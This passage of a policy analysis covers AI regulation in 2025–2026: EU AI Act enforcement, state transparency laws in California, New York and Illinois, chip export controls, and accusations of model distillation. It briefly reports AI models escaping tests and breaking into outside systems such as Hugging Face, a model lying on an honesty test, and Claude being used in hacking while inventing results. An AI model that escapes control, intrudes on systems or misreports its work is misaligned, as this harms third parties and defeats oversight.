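The duties for general-purpose models took effect on 2 August 2025, but developers have two more years to comply for models that were already on the market. The Commission could not enforce the duties until 2 August 2026. It can now demand documents, evaluate models, restrict or recall them, and fine a developer up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The AI Office's evaluation unit had 36 staff when these powers began, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with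 a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026).

Legislators postponed other parts of the Act. The rules for high-risk systems will now apply from December 2027 for systems sold separately and from August 2028 for those built into regulated products, according to *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*, a report for the Chinese business news service Yicai (高, 2026). These are the strict rules that OpenAI worked to avoid in 2022, and they have yet to take effect, while the duties for general-purpose models already apply.

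The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. It also opened channels for complaints and whistleblowers, which could give it evidence from sources other than a developer's management. In July OpenAI had confirmed that its models had escaped a test and broken into Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models. Brando Benifei, the European Parliament's lead negotiator on the Act, complained that the EU had learned of this from a company blog post. The Commission later acknowledged that OpenAI had also failed to file a required report on an incident in May, when its models escaped testing and interacted with the software repository RubyGems, according to *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough* (Soares, 2026). By then OpenAI had been a signatory of the code for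 most of a year.

In October the Commission disclosed that the AI Office had questioned OpenAI about the Hugging Face attack and Anthropic about a model that gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations. The companies had volunteered documents, but the office had found them insufficient, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), which relayed a report by Euronews.

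Lawyers disagree about whether the Act covers such cases. It generally exempts research and testing before a model goes on the market, but not testing in real-world conditions. The Commission told Soares that the duties on systemic risk apply from the start of a model's main training run until its retirement. Gianmarco Gori, a legal researcher in Brussels, replied that the Act is product legislation, built around the moment of sale, and that applying it to unreleased models raises "complex interpretive questions". The Commission's reading makes more sense as safety policy, because a model that escapes from a laboratory can do damage even if it has never been sold. If a court rejected that reading, regulators would again depend on what developers chose to tell them about their newest models.

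The EU still obtained access to the strongest models of 2026 through negotiation. Anthropic released Mythos 5, a model with powerful hacking abilities, to a limited number of approved partners in June. The EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, received it only in September, according to The New Indian Express' *EU's cybersecurity agency tests Mythos AI model after Anthropic grants access* (2026). OpenAI had given the agency its latest models, including GPT-6 Astra, somewhat earlier. Regnier credited "constructive engagement" with Anthropic. More than five weeks earlier, the AI Office had gained the power to demand access to a model, but only to check compliance when documents were insufficient or to investigate a systemic risk.

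## The transparency laws of California, New York and Illinois

On 29 September 2025, exactly a year after he vetoed SB 1047, California's Governor Newsom signed a much milder bill, SB 53. This transparency law requires developers to publish their safety practices and report incidents, but does not set the level of safety they must reach. New York adopted a similar law that December, and Illinois followed in July 2026. In all three states, a developer's main duty is to follow a safety framework it wrote itself.

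### The working group's advice

After the veto, Newsom asked a group of experts how the state should regulate frontier models. Its leaders were Fei-Fei Li of Stanford, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace and Jennifer Chayes of the University of California, Berkeley. The group's final report, published in June 2025, recommended transparency, incident reporting, outside assessment and whistleblower protections. It compared AI with tobacco, whose makers had concealed what they knew about lung cancer.

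Anthropic commented on the group's draft that March and welcomed its emphasis on transparency. It pointed out that no law required frontier developers to have a safety policy, "even one entirely of their choice", or to publish one. It thought governments could change this in a "light-touch way". Anthropic was asking the state to require its competitors to publish such a policy, as it already did voluntarily. Senator Wiener then wrote SB 53 to carry out some of the group's recommendations.

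### What SB 53 requires

As enacted, California's *SB 53* (GovBuddy, 2025) applies to any developer that trains a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, counting later fine-tuning. Most of its duties apply only to "large" frontier developers, which together with their affiliates had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year.

A large developer must write, publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risk. The statute defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute, in a single incident, to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries or more than $1 billion in damage. The definition covers only incidents in which the model gives expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, commits a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escapes control. The framework must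 describe how the company "approaches" ten topics, including capability thresholds, safeguards, outside testing, security for model weights and risks from models used inside the company. The statute sets no minimum for any of them, so a framework that described very little outside testing would arguably comply.

A large developer that releases a new or substantially modified model must publish summaries of its risk assessments, their results and the role of any outside evaluators. It can publish them in its system card, the document that leading developers already published with each new model. It must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services a confidential summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use of its models, normally every three months. This was a real addition to existing practice, because a company may use its most capable model internally for months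 before the public learns of it.

Developers must report a "critical safety incident" within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. They may not make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, except for statements that were reasonable and made in good faith.

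The whistleblower rules protect employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents. These employees may report a violation, or a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, to the attorney general, federal authorities or responsible managers. If a court finds that such a report contributed to an employee's dismissal, the company must show by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed the employee anyway. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel for reports. Only the state's general whistleblower law protects other employees.

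A large developer that breaks the publication or reporting rules, or its own framework, faces a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation. Only the attorney general can sue for it.

### Who backed the bill and who weakened it

The advocacy groups Encode Justice, Secure AI Project and Economic Security California Action sponsored SB 53. Anthropic was the only leading developer among the registered supporters listed in the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), an analysis from two days before the bill's final passage. Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI were not listed as supporters or opponents. The Chamber of Progress, the Business Software Association and the Silicon Valley Leadership Group opposed the bill. The California Chamber of Commerce, TechNet and the Computer and Communications Industry Association, whose members include Google and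 Meta, opposed it unless the legislature amended it further.

By then the legislature had already given up a good deal to opponents. It had:

- dropped annual independent audits, which would have started in 2030;
- cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million;
- raised the revenue threshold for large developers from $100 million to $500 million;
- removed contractors, including outside testers, from the whistleblower rules;
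- made summaries of internal-use risks confidential;
- limited some kinds of reportable incident to those that cause actual harm.

The audits are the most regrettable loss. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection had explained in an earlier analysis that the 2030 date would give a young auditing industry time to grow, which already answered the objection that there were too few competent auditors.

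The three associations that wanted amendments argued that the law should depend on a model's risk rather than its developer's size, since a small company could build a dangerous model. They cited the Chinese company DeepSeek as an example. The working group had given the same warning. The criticism is fair but hard to reconcile with the industry's earlier complaint that safety rules would crush start-ups, because dropping the revenue test would bring more small companies under the full rules. The associations also wanted 60 days to correct violations before any penalty, and called a $1 million fine for a paperwork error excessive.

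Anthropic endorsed the bill on 8 September. It said it would have preferred a federal law, but that "powerful AI advancements won't wait for consensus in Washington". It argued that without legal duties, developers might cut back their safety and disclosure programmes to compete. It also asked for stronger rules in future, with more detail about tests and a regulator able to update the requirements, but it did not ask the legislature to restore the audits.

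### OpenAI's alternative

In an August 2025 letter, OpenAI (2025) asked Governor Newsom to avoid duplicating rules that the company already followed elsewhere. It suggested including the EU's code of practice and agreements with CAISI, the federal testing body, in "any compliance pathway". Under this proposal, according to PYMNTS, California would have presumed that companies that had signed the code complied with the state's rules.

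The proposal had some merit, because the European code is stricter than SB 53 in several respects, such as independent testing before release. But California would have depended on a regulator in Brussels that could not enforce its rules until August 2026, and on federal agreements that developers were free to leave. The proposal would also have favoured OpenAI over Meta, which had refused to sign the code and would have faced the state's rules in full.

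SB 53 adopted a small part of the idea. The Office of Emergency Services may accept a federal law, regulation or guidance document in place of the state's incident-reporting rules if it is at least substantially equivalent to them. The provision does not mention the EU code or change the duty to publish and follow a framework.

### The accusation of regulatory capture

On 14 October 2025, two weeks after Newsom signed SB 53, David Sacks, a technology investor who was then the White House's AI adviser, accused Anthropic of running "a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". He was responding on X to an essay in which Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, had described his fear of what AI might become. Sacks said the company was chiefly responsible for a frenzy of state regulation that was harming start-ups. Amodei replied a week later that the law exempted companies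 with less than $500 million in annual revenue and that Anthropic had supported the exemption.

SB 53 is unlikely to drive start-ups out of business. A smaller company that trains a model above the computing threshold must still publish basic facts about it, report incidents and follow the whistleblower rules. But the law's civil penalties apply only to large developers, and few start-ups could afford to train such a model.

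Amodei's answer does not cover rivals of Anthropic's own size. They might have had to do more new work than Anthropic, which said the bill would "formalize practices" it already followed. As with the European code, Anthropic's advantage was probably small, because its main rivals had frameworks too.

Sacks also exaggerated Anthropic's role. SB 53 came from a state senator, three advocacy groups and a panel appointed by the governor, and Anthropic endorsed it three days after the last amendments. Those amendments mostly moved the text towards the trade associations' position. If anyone captured the bill, by Carpenter and Moss's definition, the companies that wanted less regulation did. Even that would be weak capture, because California had no such law before.

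### New York's retreat

The New York legislature passed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in June 2025, three months before California passed SB 53. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025) would have prohibited a large developer from releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The developer's safety protocol would have had to describe protections that, if implemented, would "appropriately reduce" that risk. A court could therefore have found a protocol inadequate even if the developer had followed it fully.

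Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill in December, but only after the legislature agreed to rewrite it, according to Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026). In her memorandum, quoted in Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), she objected to broad obligations "without adequate specificity". In March 2026 she signed the amendments, the New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, which repealed the original text and replaced it with one largely copied from SB 53.

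| | California, SB 53 | New York, as passed | New York, as amended | Illinois, SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| In force | January 2026 | Replaced before taking effect | January 2027 | Mostly January 2027; framework and audits from 2028 |
| Companies with full duties | Revenue above $500 million | More than $100 million spent on training frontier models | Revenue above $500 million | Revenue above $500 million |
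| Ban on unreasonably risky releases | No | Yes | No | No |
| Deadline for reporting incidents | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Compulsory outside audit | No | No | No | Every year |
| Special whistleblower rules | Yes | No | No | Yes |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million | $10 million, then $30 million | $1 million, then $3 million | $1 million, then $3 million |

New York kept or added a few stricter provisions. A company's framework must describe "in detail" how it handles each topic, and a new office in the Department of Financial Services, funded by large developers, can write rules and consider further reporting requirements. These powers could matter a good deal because they let the office respond to evasive frameworks without waiting for the legislature.

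The politics of RAISE were more complicated than those of SB 53. Anthropic took no official position while the bill was before the legislature, but Clark complained in June 2025 that it was too broad and that its fines might endanger smaller companies, although it covered only developers that had spent more than $100 million on training. In November 2025, a political group funded by Andreessen Horowitz and by Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, announced that it would campaign against Alex Bores, the bill's sponsor in the Assembly. Anthropic and OpenAI both expressed support after Hochul secured the weaker version. Hochul's objection that the bill was vague was reasonable, since "unreasonable risk" would have left developers guessing what a court might decide. A more specific safety standard would also have met her objection, but the amendments removed the standard altogether.

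### Audits and liability in Illinois

Illinois was the third state to adopt a transparency law for frontier AI developers and the first to require independent audits, according to *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026). Most of the Illinois law takes effect in January 2027, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini.

The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, in the version that one chamber sent to the other, would give auditors access to all the materials they reasonably need, including unredacted versions of what the company publishes. The auditor and the company could not have a financial interest in each other, and the auditor's fee could not depend on the result. The auditor would report whether the company has substantially complied, describe any material deviations and assess the company's internal controls. The company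 would then have to publish a summary and a redacted copy of the report within 30 days.

*Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks* (Dougherty, 2026) reports that OpenAI and Anthropic both supported the Illinois bill. TechNet objected that auditors would have to make "highly subjective determinations" without national standards. The bill passed the House unanimously, and only five senators voted against it. Caitlin Niedermeyer of OpenAI told a Senate committee that Illinois, California and New York could together set a national direction, though the company still preferred federal rules. Illinois also let developers substitute federal rules more broadly than California had. A company can satisfy the whole Act by meeting an approved federal standard, but that standard must itself require independent audits. A developer would choose this option by filing a declaration,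 according to Morrison Foerster's *States Build Regulatory Interoperability into Frontier AI Laws*.

OpenAI also backed a different Illinois bill, SB 3444. According to Fortune (2026), it would have shielded frontier developers from liability when their models caused 100 or more deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage. The bill, titled the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act* (Illinois General Assembly, 2026), would have protected a developer only if it had not caused the harm intentionally or recklessly and had published a safety protocol and a transparency report. The developer could have met the publishing requirement by agreeing to the EU's safety requirements or by making a suitable agreement with a federal agency.

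SB 3444 used the same idea as OpenAI's letter to Newsom. In California, compliance elsewhere would have saved a company some paperwork, but under SB 3444 it could have protected a merely negligent company from paying for a catastrophe. Anthropic opposed the bill as a "get-out-of-jail-free card". SB 315, by contrast, leaves existing rights to sue unchanged.

### A promise the company can rewrite

Even the Illinois auditors will mostly check whether a company did what it said it would do. Scott Wisor of the Secure AI Project, who helped shape the bill, told Dougherty that a company could follow its framework exactly and still release something dangerous. Under SB 53, a company can also weaken its framework without anyone's approval, though it must publish any material change and a justification within 30 days.

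Anthropic's case shows how little SB 53 restricts changes to a developer's safety commitments. Shortly before the law took effect, Anthropic published a separate Frontier Compliance Framework to comply with it and kept its Responsible Scaling Policy as a voluntary document. It said the law ensured that developers could not abandon their commitments "quietly" as competition intensified. In February 2026 it issued version 3.0 of the voluntary policy, which openly dropped its commitment to pause development if it could not meet its own safety requirements. SB 53 would not have prevented this change even if the commitment had been in the compliance framework.

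Brittney Gallagher, writing for the Midas Project, a watchdog group that had supported SB 53, says in *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments* that the compliance framework is much thinner than the voluntary policy and attaches no binding safeguards to its risk levels. Anthropic says the framework sets out capability tiers, the company's approach to safeguards and how it protects model weights. The two descriptions are compatible, because a company can explain its approach at length without promising a particular safeguard. Any company with good lawyers would probably separate its ambitions from its legal obligations, because SB 53 penalises companies for breaking their commitments but doesn't penalise them for committing to little.

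Holden Karnofsky, who had helped design the original policy, gave another reason for the change. Gallagher quotes him as saying that the old version created "an enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems lack relevant capabilities". If Anthropic's testers found that a model had crossed certain thresholds before the required safeguards were ready, the company would have had to slow down while its competitors continued. Karnofsky did not believe that Anthropic had made any unreasonable judgements under this pressure, but outsiders had little means of checking because the evidence was the company's own.

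This matters to a regulator because the absence of a warning becomes weaker evidence that a model is safe. In the earlier example of 1,000 imaginary models, the developer warned about 90% of the 300 dangerous ones, and a model without a warning had about a 5% chance of being dangerous. If fear of a costly pause reduces the warning rate to 50%, 150 dangerous models get no warning, alongside 630 safe ones, and that chance rises to about 19%. Testers can cause this drop without lying if they decide against a warning whenever results are doubtful.

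The pressure should grow with the amount an unwelcome finding would cost the developer. Anthropic showed that it could act against its short-term interest when it took precautions with Claude Opus 4 in 2025, but it still released the model. A finding that stopped development would have cost the company far more.

Removing the pause commitment should therefore make Anthropic's risk reports more candid, but a candid report will have fewer consequences. The new policy also promised regular public reports on risk. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief scientist, defended dropping the pause commitment on competitive grounds, telling TIME that the company could not make unilateral commitments while competitors were "blazing ahead". This is consistent with Anthropic's long-standing argument for staying at the frontier. It also shows the limits of SB 53, which Anthropic had endorsed five months earlier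 and had said would reduce the pressure to cut back safety programmes. The law does protect disclosure from that pressure, but a competitor that discloses everything can still keep developing its models, so the pressure not to pause remains.

One remedy would be to have independent evaluators, rather than the developer, decide whether a model had crossed a threshold, which would give the developer's staff less opportunity to resolve doubts in the company's favour. Another would be to apply the same pause to every developer, which would reduce the competitive disadvantage of admitting danger. None of the three state laws includes either remedy.

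### The first year

SB 53 mainly required Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI to do things they already did. That has some value, because the attorney general can now sue a company that misleads the public about its safety tests. In August 2025, according to Gallagher, xAI promised not to deploy a model that lied more than half the time on an honesty test. A week later it released one that lied 71.9% of the time, saying that the threshold did not apply to a coding model. Under SB 53, the attorney general could now challenge such an excuse in court.

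Two releases in February 2026 raised similar questions. OpenAI classified GPT-5.3-Codex as highly capable in cybersecurity, and its safety framework appeared to require that such models have safeguards against misalignment, the danger that a model pursues goals its developer did not intend. OpenAI said the wording was ambiguous and that the safeguards applied only to models that could also act autonomously for long periods. Google released an improved version of its Deep Think system and relied on tests of an older model, though it later said it had done additional tests. A week after the release, it published a safety report for a new model, which Deep Think seems to have already been using. If so, users had access to a new frontier model for a week before its safety report appeared, while SB 53 requires the report by the day of release.

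A fine would be unlikely to change either company's behaviour. Gallagher says Anthropic's revenue was running at nearly $20 billion a year in early 2026, so the maximum penalty for one violation would be less than half an hour's revenue. The publicity from a lawsuit might hurt the companies more than the fine.

The public could not judge the reporting system in 2026, because incident reports are exempt from California's public records law and the Office of Emergency Services will not publish its first anonymous summary until 2027. The definition of an incident is narrow. When a model escapes control without killing or injuring anyone or causing a catastrophe, the developer has to report it only if the model deceived the developer to get around its controls, outside a test designed to provoke such deception, and in a way that shows materially greater catastrophic risk. The attack on Hugging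 Face by OpenAI's models in July 2026 may not have met that definition. New York's original bill would have covered a model that acted without a user's request, or a critical failure of the developer's controls, if the event showed an increased risk of critical harm.

According to the technology blogger Alex Goryachev, OpenAI asked California's lawmakers on 22 August to strengthen SB 53 by requiring developers to monitor frontier models during training and testing, citing its own failure at Hugging Face. The requirement would impose costs on OpenAI as well as its rivals. Outsiders could verify at least part of the evidence for it, because the models had broken into another company's systems.

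## Chip export controls and reports of model copying by Chinese developers

American limits on selling advanced AI chips to China require almost no work from Anthropic, unlike the state transparency laws, which required at least some from the companies that endorsed them. Anthropic buys chips, does not offer Claude in China and competes with the Chinese developers that the limits target. Nvidia, the leading chip designer, accused Anthropic in 2025 of manipulating regulators. In 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI also accused Chinese developers of copying their models, and officials took up the accusation.

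### How the controls work

In 2022 the Biden administration began requiring licences for certain advanced chips bound for China, according to ABC News' *What to know about Nvidia, its chips and US export policy* (2026). The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) decides licence applications. It classifies chips partly by total processing performance, which is roughly the number of operations per second multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers involved. The rules also cover chips that foreign factories make with American technology, including Nvidia processors made in Taiwan. BIS almost always rejects applications under a "presumption of denial", but applicants have a real chance under case-by-case review.

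In January 2025 the outgoing administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which would have sorted countries into three tiers. Close allies would have faced few restrictions, most other countries limits on chip quantities, and adversaries strict controls. CSIS's *The AI Diffusion Framework* explains that the rule regulated imports as well as where buyers could deploy chips and how they had to secure them. The rule also controlled exports of some model weights.

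A licence governs the sale of a chip but does not show where the chip goes next. One proposal is to check a chip's location by timing its reply to a coded message from a server at a known place. Light travels about 300 kilometres in a millisecond, so if a server in Singapore receives the reply within 10 milliseconds of sending the message, the chip must be within 1,500 kilometres and therefore outside mainland China. A slow reply proves little, because ordinary network delays can also cause one. The Chip Security Act, which Senator Tom Cotton introduced in May 2025, would require location checks on controlled chips. Nvidia has warned that hackers could exploit any back door or "kill switch" built into a chip.

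Another proposal would make cloud providers check the identity of customers who rent large amounts of computing power. A Chinese company that could not legally buy an Nvidia chip could still rent one abroad, as TechSpot's *US closes the AI chip loophole* describes. Location checks would not catch this, since the chip stays where the seller said it would be.

### Anthropic's requests and Nvidia's reply

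In March 2025 Anthropic asked the Trump administration to restrict the H20, a weaker chip that Nvidia could still sell to China. It also wanted countries to sign anti-smuggling agreements with the United States before hosting certain data centres with more than 50,000 American chips, according to Export Compliance Daily's *AI Firm Calls on Trump to Tighten Chip Controls* (2025). That month OpenAI proposed to the White House keeping the three tiers of countries but admitting more countries to the top one.

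Anthropic's *Securing America's compute advantage* (April 2025) asked for a stronger Diffusion Rule. The rule let buyers in middle-tier countries obtain the equivalent of 1,700 Nvidia H100 chips, worth about $40 million, without a licence. Anthropic wanted this limit lowered because smugglers could repeatedly buy just under it. It also wanted more money for enforcement, and more chips for middle-tier countries with secure data centres. It estimated that by 2027 a country with older chips could pay ten times as much to train a model. It cited smuggling cases worth hundreds of millions of dollars and said that smugglers had hidden processors in "prosthetic baby bumps" and packed them alongside live lobsters.

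Nvidia called these anecdotes "tall tales" and accused Anthropic of trying to "manipulate regulators to capture victory in AI" (Nolan, 2025, *Nvidia slams Anthropic for telling ‘tall tales’*). Anthropic answered that national security was bigger than any one company's interest. The National (2025) traced the anecdotes to a 2022 story on the hardware site Wccftech. Wccftech said the unusual incidents it had reported mostly involved consumer PC parts, which made them poor examples for Anthropic's claim about AI data centres.

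The evidence of large-scale smuggling has become much stronger since then. Anthropic's *2028* (2026) recounts that federal prosecutors charged a co-founder of the server maker Supermicro and two others with diverting $2.5 billion worth of servers to China. In *No Red Flags*, Nanos, Patel and Sherman (2026) estimate that restricted Nvidia chips drawing more than 1.5 gigawatts, about one and a half times the output of a typical nuclear reactor, have ended up in China. The value of the servers China reports importing from Taiwan is 75 times more than Taiwan reports sending there. China records where a product was made and Taiwan records its first destination, so much of the difference is goods that passed through other countries. Servers arriving through Malaysia and Indonesia averaged $350,000 to $450,000 each, which suggests they contained AI chips.

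Anyone can look up these trade figures, which makes them better evidence than a developer's anecdote. They do not measure smuggling exactly, because the category includes ordinary servers and some of the 2026 shipments may have been licensed. But when Nvidia ridiculed the lobster anecdote, it did not answer the larger claim about smuggling.

Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, raised the more serious objection that Huawei would supply any customer Nvidia had to abandon. *2028* cites an analysis of the two companies' plans in which Huawei produces only 4% as much total computing power as Nvidia in 2026 and 2% in 2027. It also cites an estimate that the United States would have about 11 times as much computing power as China's AI sector if it tightened the controls. On those figures, Huawei could not replace Nvidia soon. It might eventually, and ChinAI's *Anthropic’s Dogma on US-China AI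 Competition*, by the political scientist Jeffrey Ding, warns that controls may speed up China's own chip industry. How much that matters depends on how soon AI changes the balance of power. Anthropic expected transformative systems by 2028, while Ding thinks the effects could take a decade or more.

### The accusations of copying

Distillation means training one model, the student, on the outputs of another, the teacher. In the original method, from 2015, the student learned to match the teacher's probabilities. If the teacher assigned a picture probabilities of 0.7 for cat, 0.2 for fox and 0.1 for dog, the student learned all three numbers, which carry more information than the label "cat". Customers of a commercial model usually see only its text, so a developer that wants to imitate it sends many prompts, collects the answers and trains its own model to predict them. The open-model researcher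 Nathan Lambert, in Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?*, says this is better described as training on synthetic data. The teacher can also grade the student's attempts, and the student learns from the grades.

Developers routinely distil their own models into smaller, cheaper ones. According to Taipei Times (2026), OpenAI told the House select committee on China on 12 February 2026 that DeepSeek was distilling American models to "free-ride" on their capabilities, using "new, obfuscated methods" to avoid detection. Eleven days later, in *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), Anthropic accused three Chinese companies of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to conduct more than 16 million exchanges with Claude.

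| Developer | Exchanges | What it sought | How Anthropic identified it |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Reasoning, grading, and censorship-safe answers to political questions | Request metadata that led to specific researchers |
| Moonshot AI | Over 3.4 million | Coding, tool use, computer use and vision | Metadata that matched senior employees' public profiles |
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | Coding and tool use | Metadata, infrastructure and the timing of its product plans |

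The companies bought access from resellers, one of which ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once. When Anthropic released a new model, MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours.

DeepSeek, the company OpenAI had singled out, accounted for 150,000 of these exchanges, less than 1% of the total. It reported in 2025 that it had trained smaller versions of its R1 model on about 800,000 examples, so MiniMax's 13 million exchanges could have made a considerable difference to a model, while DeepSeek's would probably have made a modest one.

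### What outsiders could check

Anthropic published totals, an approximate sample prompt and a general description of its methods, but no records that would let an outsider test the attribution. It said that other companies had in some cases seen the same actors on their platforms, and that it was sharing technical details with other developers, cloud providers and authorities. Yusuf Mahmood testified to a House committee in April 2026 that Google and xAI had made similar accusations. The companies' agreement is weaker corroboration than it seems, because every American developer benefits if Congress believes the charge. Mahmood's sources included OpenAI's letter and a Google report, so his testimony partly repeated the companies' evidence.

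Better support came from the technology writer Kevin Xu, who visited all three accused companies. In *Why Do (Some) Chinese AI Labs Distill?* (2026), Xu accepted that some Chinese developers distil American models and tried to explain why. He argued that independent companies are desperate for good data, while those inside large technology groups can draw on their parent companies' users for it.

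DeepSeek had already denied an earlier version of the accusation in exchanges with the reviewers of its 2025 *Nature* paper. It said R1 had not learned by copying reasoning examples from OpenAI's models, though its web data might have included text that such models generated. DeepSeek has not published that data, so outsiders cannot check the denial either.

Anthropic also argued that copied models are unlikely to keep the original's safeguards. CAISI found that one version of DeepSeek's R1 complied with 94% of overtly malicious requests when testers used a common technique for bypassing refusals, compared with 8% for American models. Anyone can repeat that test because the weights are public. The result shows that R1's safeguards were weak, but not that distillation was the reason, since a company that trains a model from scratch can also neglect safety.

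Lambert objected mainly to the term "distillation attack". According to bayesiansapien's *The Distillation Panic* (2026), a summary of Lambert's essay of the same name, he argued that the term confuses a standard technique with fraud and jailbreaking, and that the resulting bills could harm American companies that build on Chinese models. A reader of Interconnects added that Anthropic's ban on using Claude to develop competing models applies to everybody, including American academics. Ding doubted that Anthropic was the right company to complain, since it had paid $1.5 billion to settle accusations of pirating half a million books.

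The settlement is not evidence for or against the accusations. Lambert's point is more useful to a legislator, because a law could punish false identities and evasion of access bans without restricting ordinary distillation. Such a law would protect Anthropic from the conduct it described but would not help it against a legitimate competitor.

### What changed in policy

The US government responded quickly to the accusations. In April 2026 Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, issued a memo condemning distillation campaigns by China and other foreign actors, according to ASIS International. He also called legitimate distillation a "vital part" of producing open models, according to LawAI. By mid-May the House Foreign Affairs Committee had unanimously approved a bill on the subject. Anthropic asked Congress to state clearly that distillation attacks are illegal and to make it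 easier for American developers to share information about them. Government action short of a complete ban will probably achieve little because resellers will adapt, according to Lawfare.

Anthropic mostly lost on chip export controls until late 2026. In May 2025, the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the Diffusion Rule, after industry and allied governments protested. It had restricted sales of Nvidia's H20 chip to China in April, but relented in July. In December, President Trump said Nvidia could sell the more powerful H200 to approved Chinese customers, with 25% of the proceeds going to the US government. In January 2026, BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* moved the H200 and similar chips from a presumption of denial to case-by-case review.

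In November, BIS made the change Anthropic had wanted on rented chips. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) describes the rule, which took effect on 19 November. Exporters need a licence for chips if they know that a data centre will use them to provide "significant" computing power to companies headquartered in China or certain other countries. The threshold is 12 million units of total processing performance, or roughly 760 H100s. Data centres that already serve such customers have 90 days to obtain a licence. BIS also began requiring licences for advanced chips sent to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, but exempted qualifying American-owned buyers. The burden therefore falls on Nvidia, local data centre companies and their Chinese customers, while American cloud companies may gain business.

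Even so, the controls have large gaps. None of the changes that Morrison Foerster lists reverses the January policy on the H200. Nanos and colleagues point out that Chinese companies can still build data centres in the United States and use them from abroad. The rule also formally repealed most of the Diffusion Rule, including its control on model weights, one of the few parts that applied directly to frontier developers. The Remote Access Security Act, on cloud access, and the MATCH Act, on chipmaking equipment, were still pending in Congress.

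Anthropic had asked in May for action on foreign data centres, but the November rule has other explanations. BIS (2026) announced, unusually, that the Treasury and the National Security Council had written and directed it. Stuttaford's *Nvidia* (2026) describes the rule as one result of the scandal over smuggled Nvidia chips, which led senators to question Huang that December. Trump was also preparing for talks with President Xi Jinping, according to Outlook India's *US-China AI Chip War* (2026). Nothing shows that Anthropic's lobbying caused the rule, so the rule would not count as capture by Carpenter and Moss's standard. Nvidia more plausibly influenced the relaxations of 2025, though allied governments wanted some of them too.

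### Security and commercial motives

The security argument is that the Chinese government would use advanced AI for war, hacking and repression, and that limiting its access to chips would slow it down. Anthropic adds that a close race would pressure developers in both countries to skip safety work. The commercial argument is that Chinese developers offer capable models cheaply, so Anthropic gains if they have fewer chips. Export controls may also make it easier for American buyers to get chips while supplies are short.

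A company motivated by security would lobby for the controls, and so would one motivated by profit. The two rates in the earlier formula for updating on a warning are therefore about equal, so the lobbying does not change a regulator's estimate of Anthropic's motive. Cases in which security and profit favor different policies would be better evidence.

In September 2025 Anthropic stopped serving companies under Chinese ownership, which Amodei later said cost it several hundred million dollars in revenue. This supports the security explanation only somewhat, because the ban also makes Claude harder for competitors to copy. Anthropic's opposition in 2024 to California's proposed identity checks on cloud customers counts against that explanation. The checks would have burdened its backers Amazon and Google, but a company worried about Chinese access to computing power had good reason to want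 them, unless it expected federal rules to do the same job.

Some of Anthropic's staff held these views before they joined the company. Ding notes that several former Biden officials who shaped AI policy now work there. One of them, Tarun Chhabra (2025), told the Senate that Chinese developers use distillation to make up for their shortage of computing power. His government record makes it more likely that he was sincere, but he was also defending controls he had helped to design.

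In April 2025 Anthropic cited DeepSeek's complaints about chip shortages as proof that export controls worked. In February 2026 it attributed the rapid progress of Chinese developers largely to copying. It said this copying requires advanced chips and so "reinforce[s] the rationale for export controls". Both claims may be true, but together they would let Anthropic treat either slow or rapid progress as an equally good reason for tighter controls.

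A prediction made in advance would be more informative, and *2028* comes close to making one. It estimated the American lead in May 2026 at several months or more, and said that action against distillation and evasion of the chip controls might extend it to between 12 and 24 months by 2028. The November rule makes part of this testable, provided that someone other than an American developer measures the lead. If enforcement is effective and the lead still does not grow, a company that wants the controls for security should be prepared to reconsider them. In autumn 2026 Amodei proposed that the United States coordinate with China on safety while "holding the line on export controls", as he later summarized it. That leaves open whether Anthropic would support relaxing any of the controls in exchange for limits on Chinese AI that outsiders could verify.

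## Claude Mythos Preview and the US government's response in 2026

Anthropic's warnings about biology in 2023 did not lead to a federal law. In 2026, its warnings about hacking changed American policy within two months, though not in the way the company wanted.

### The espionage report of November 2025

Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) described how hackers misled Claude about their purpose and used it to attack about 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic said it had "high confidence" that the Chinese state sponsored the group. According to the law firm Paul, Weiss, the report claimed that Claude carried out 80 to 90% of the operation on its own. Anthropic also admitted that Claude often overstated its findings and sometimes invented results.

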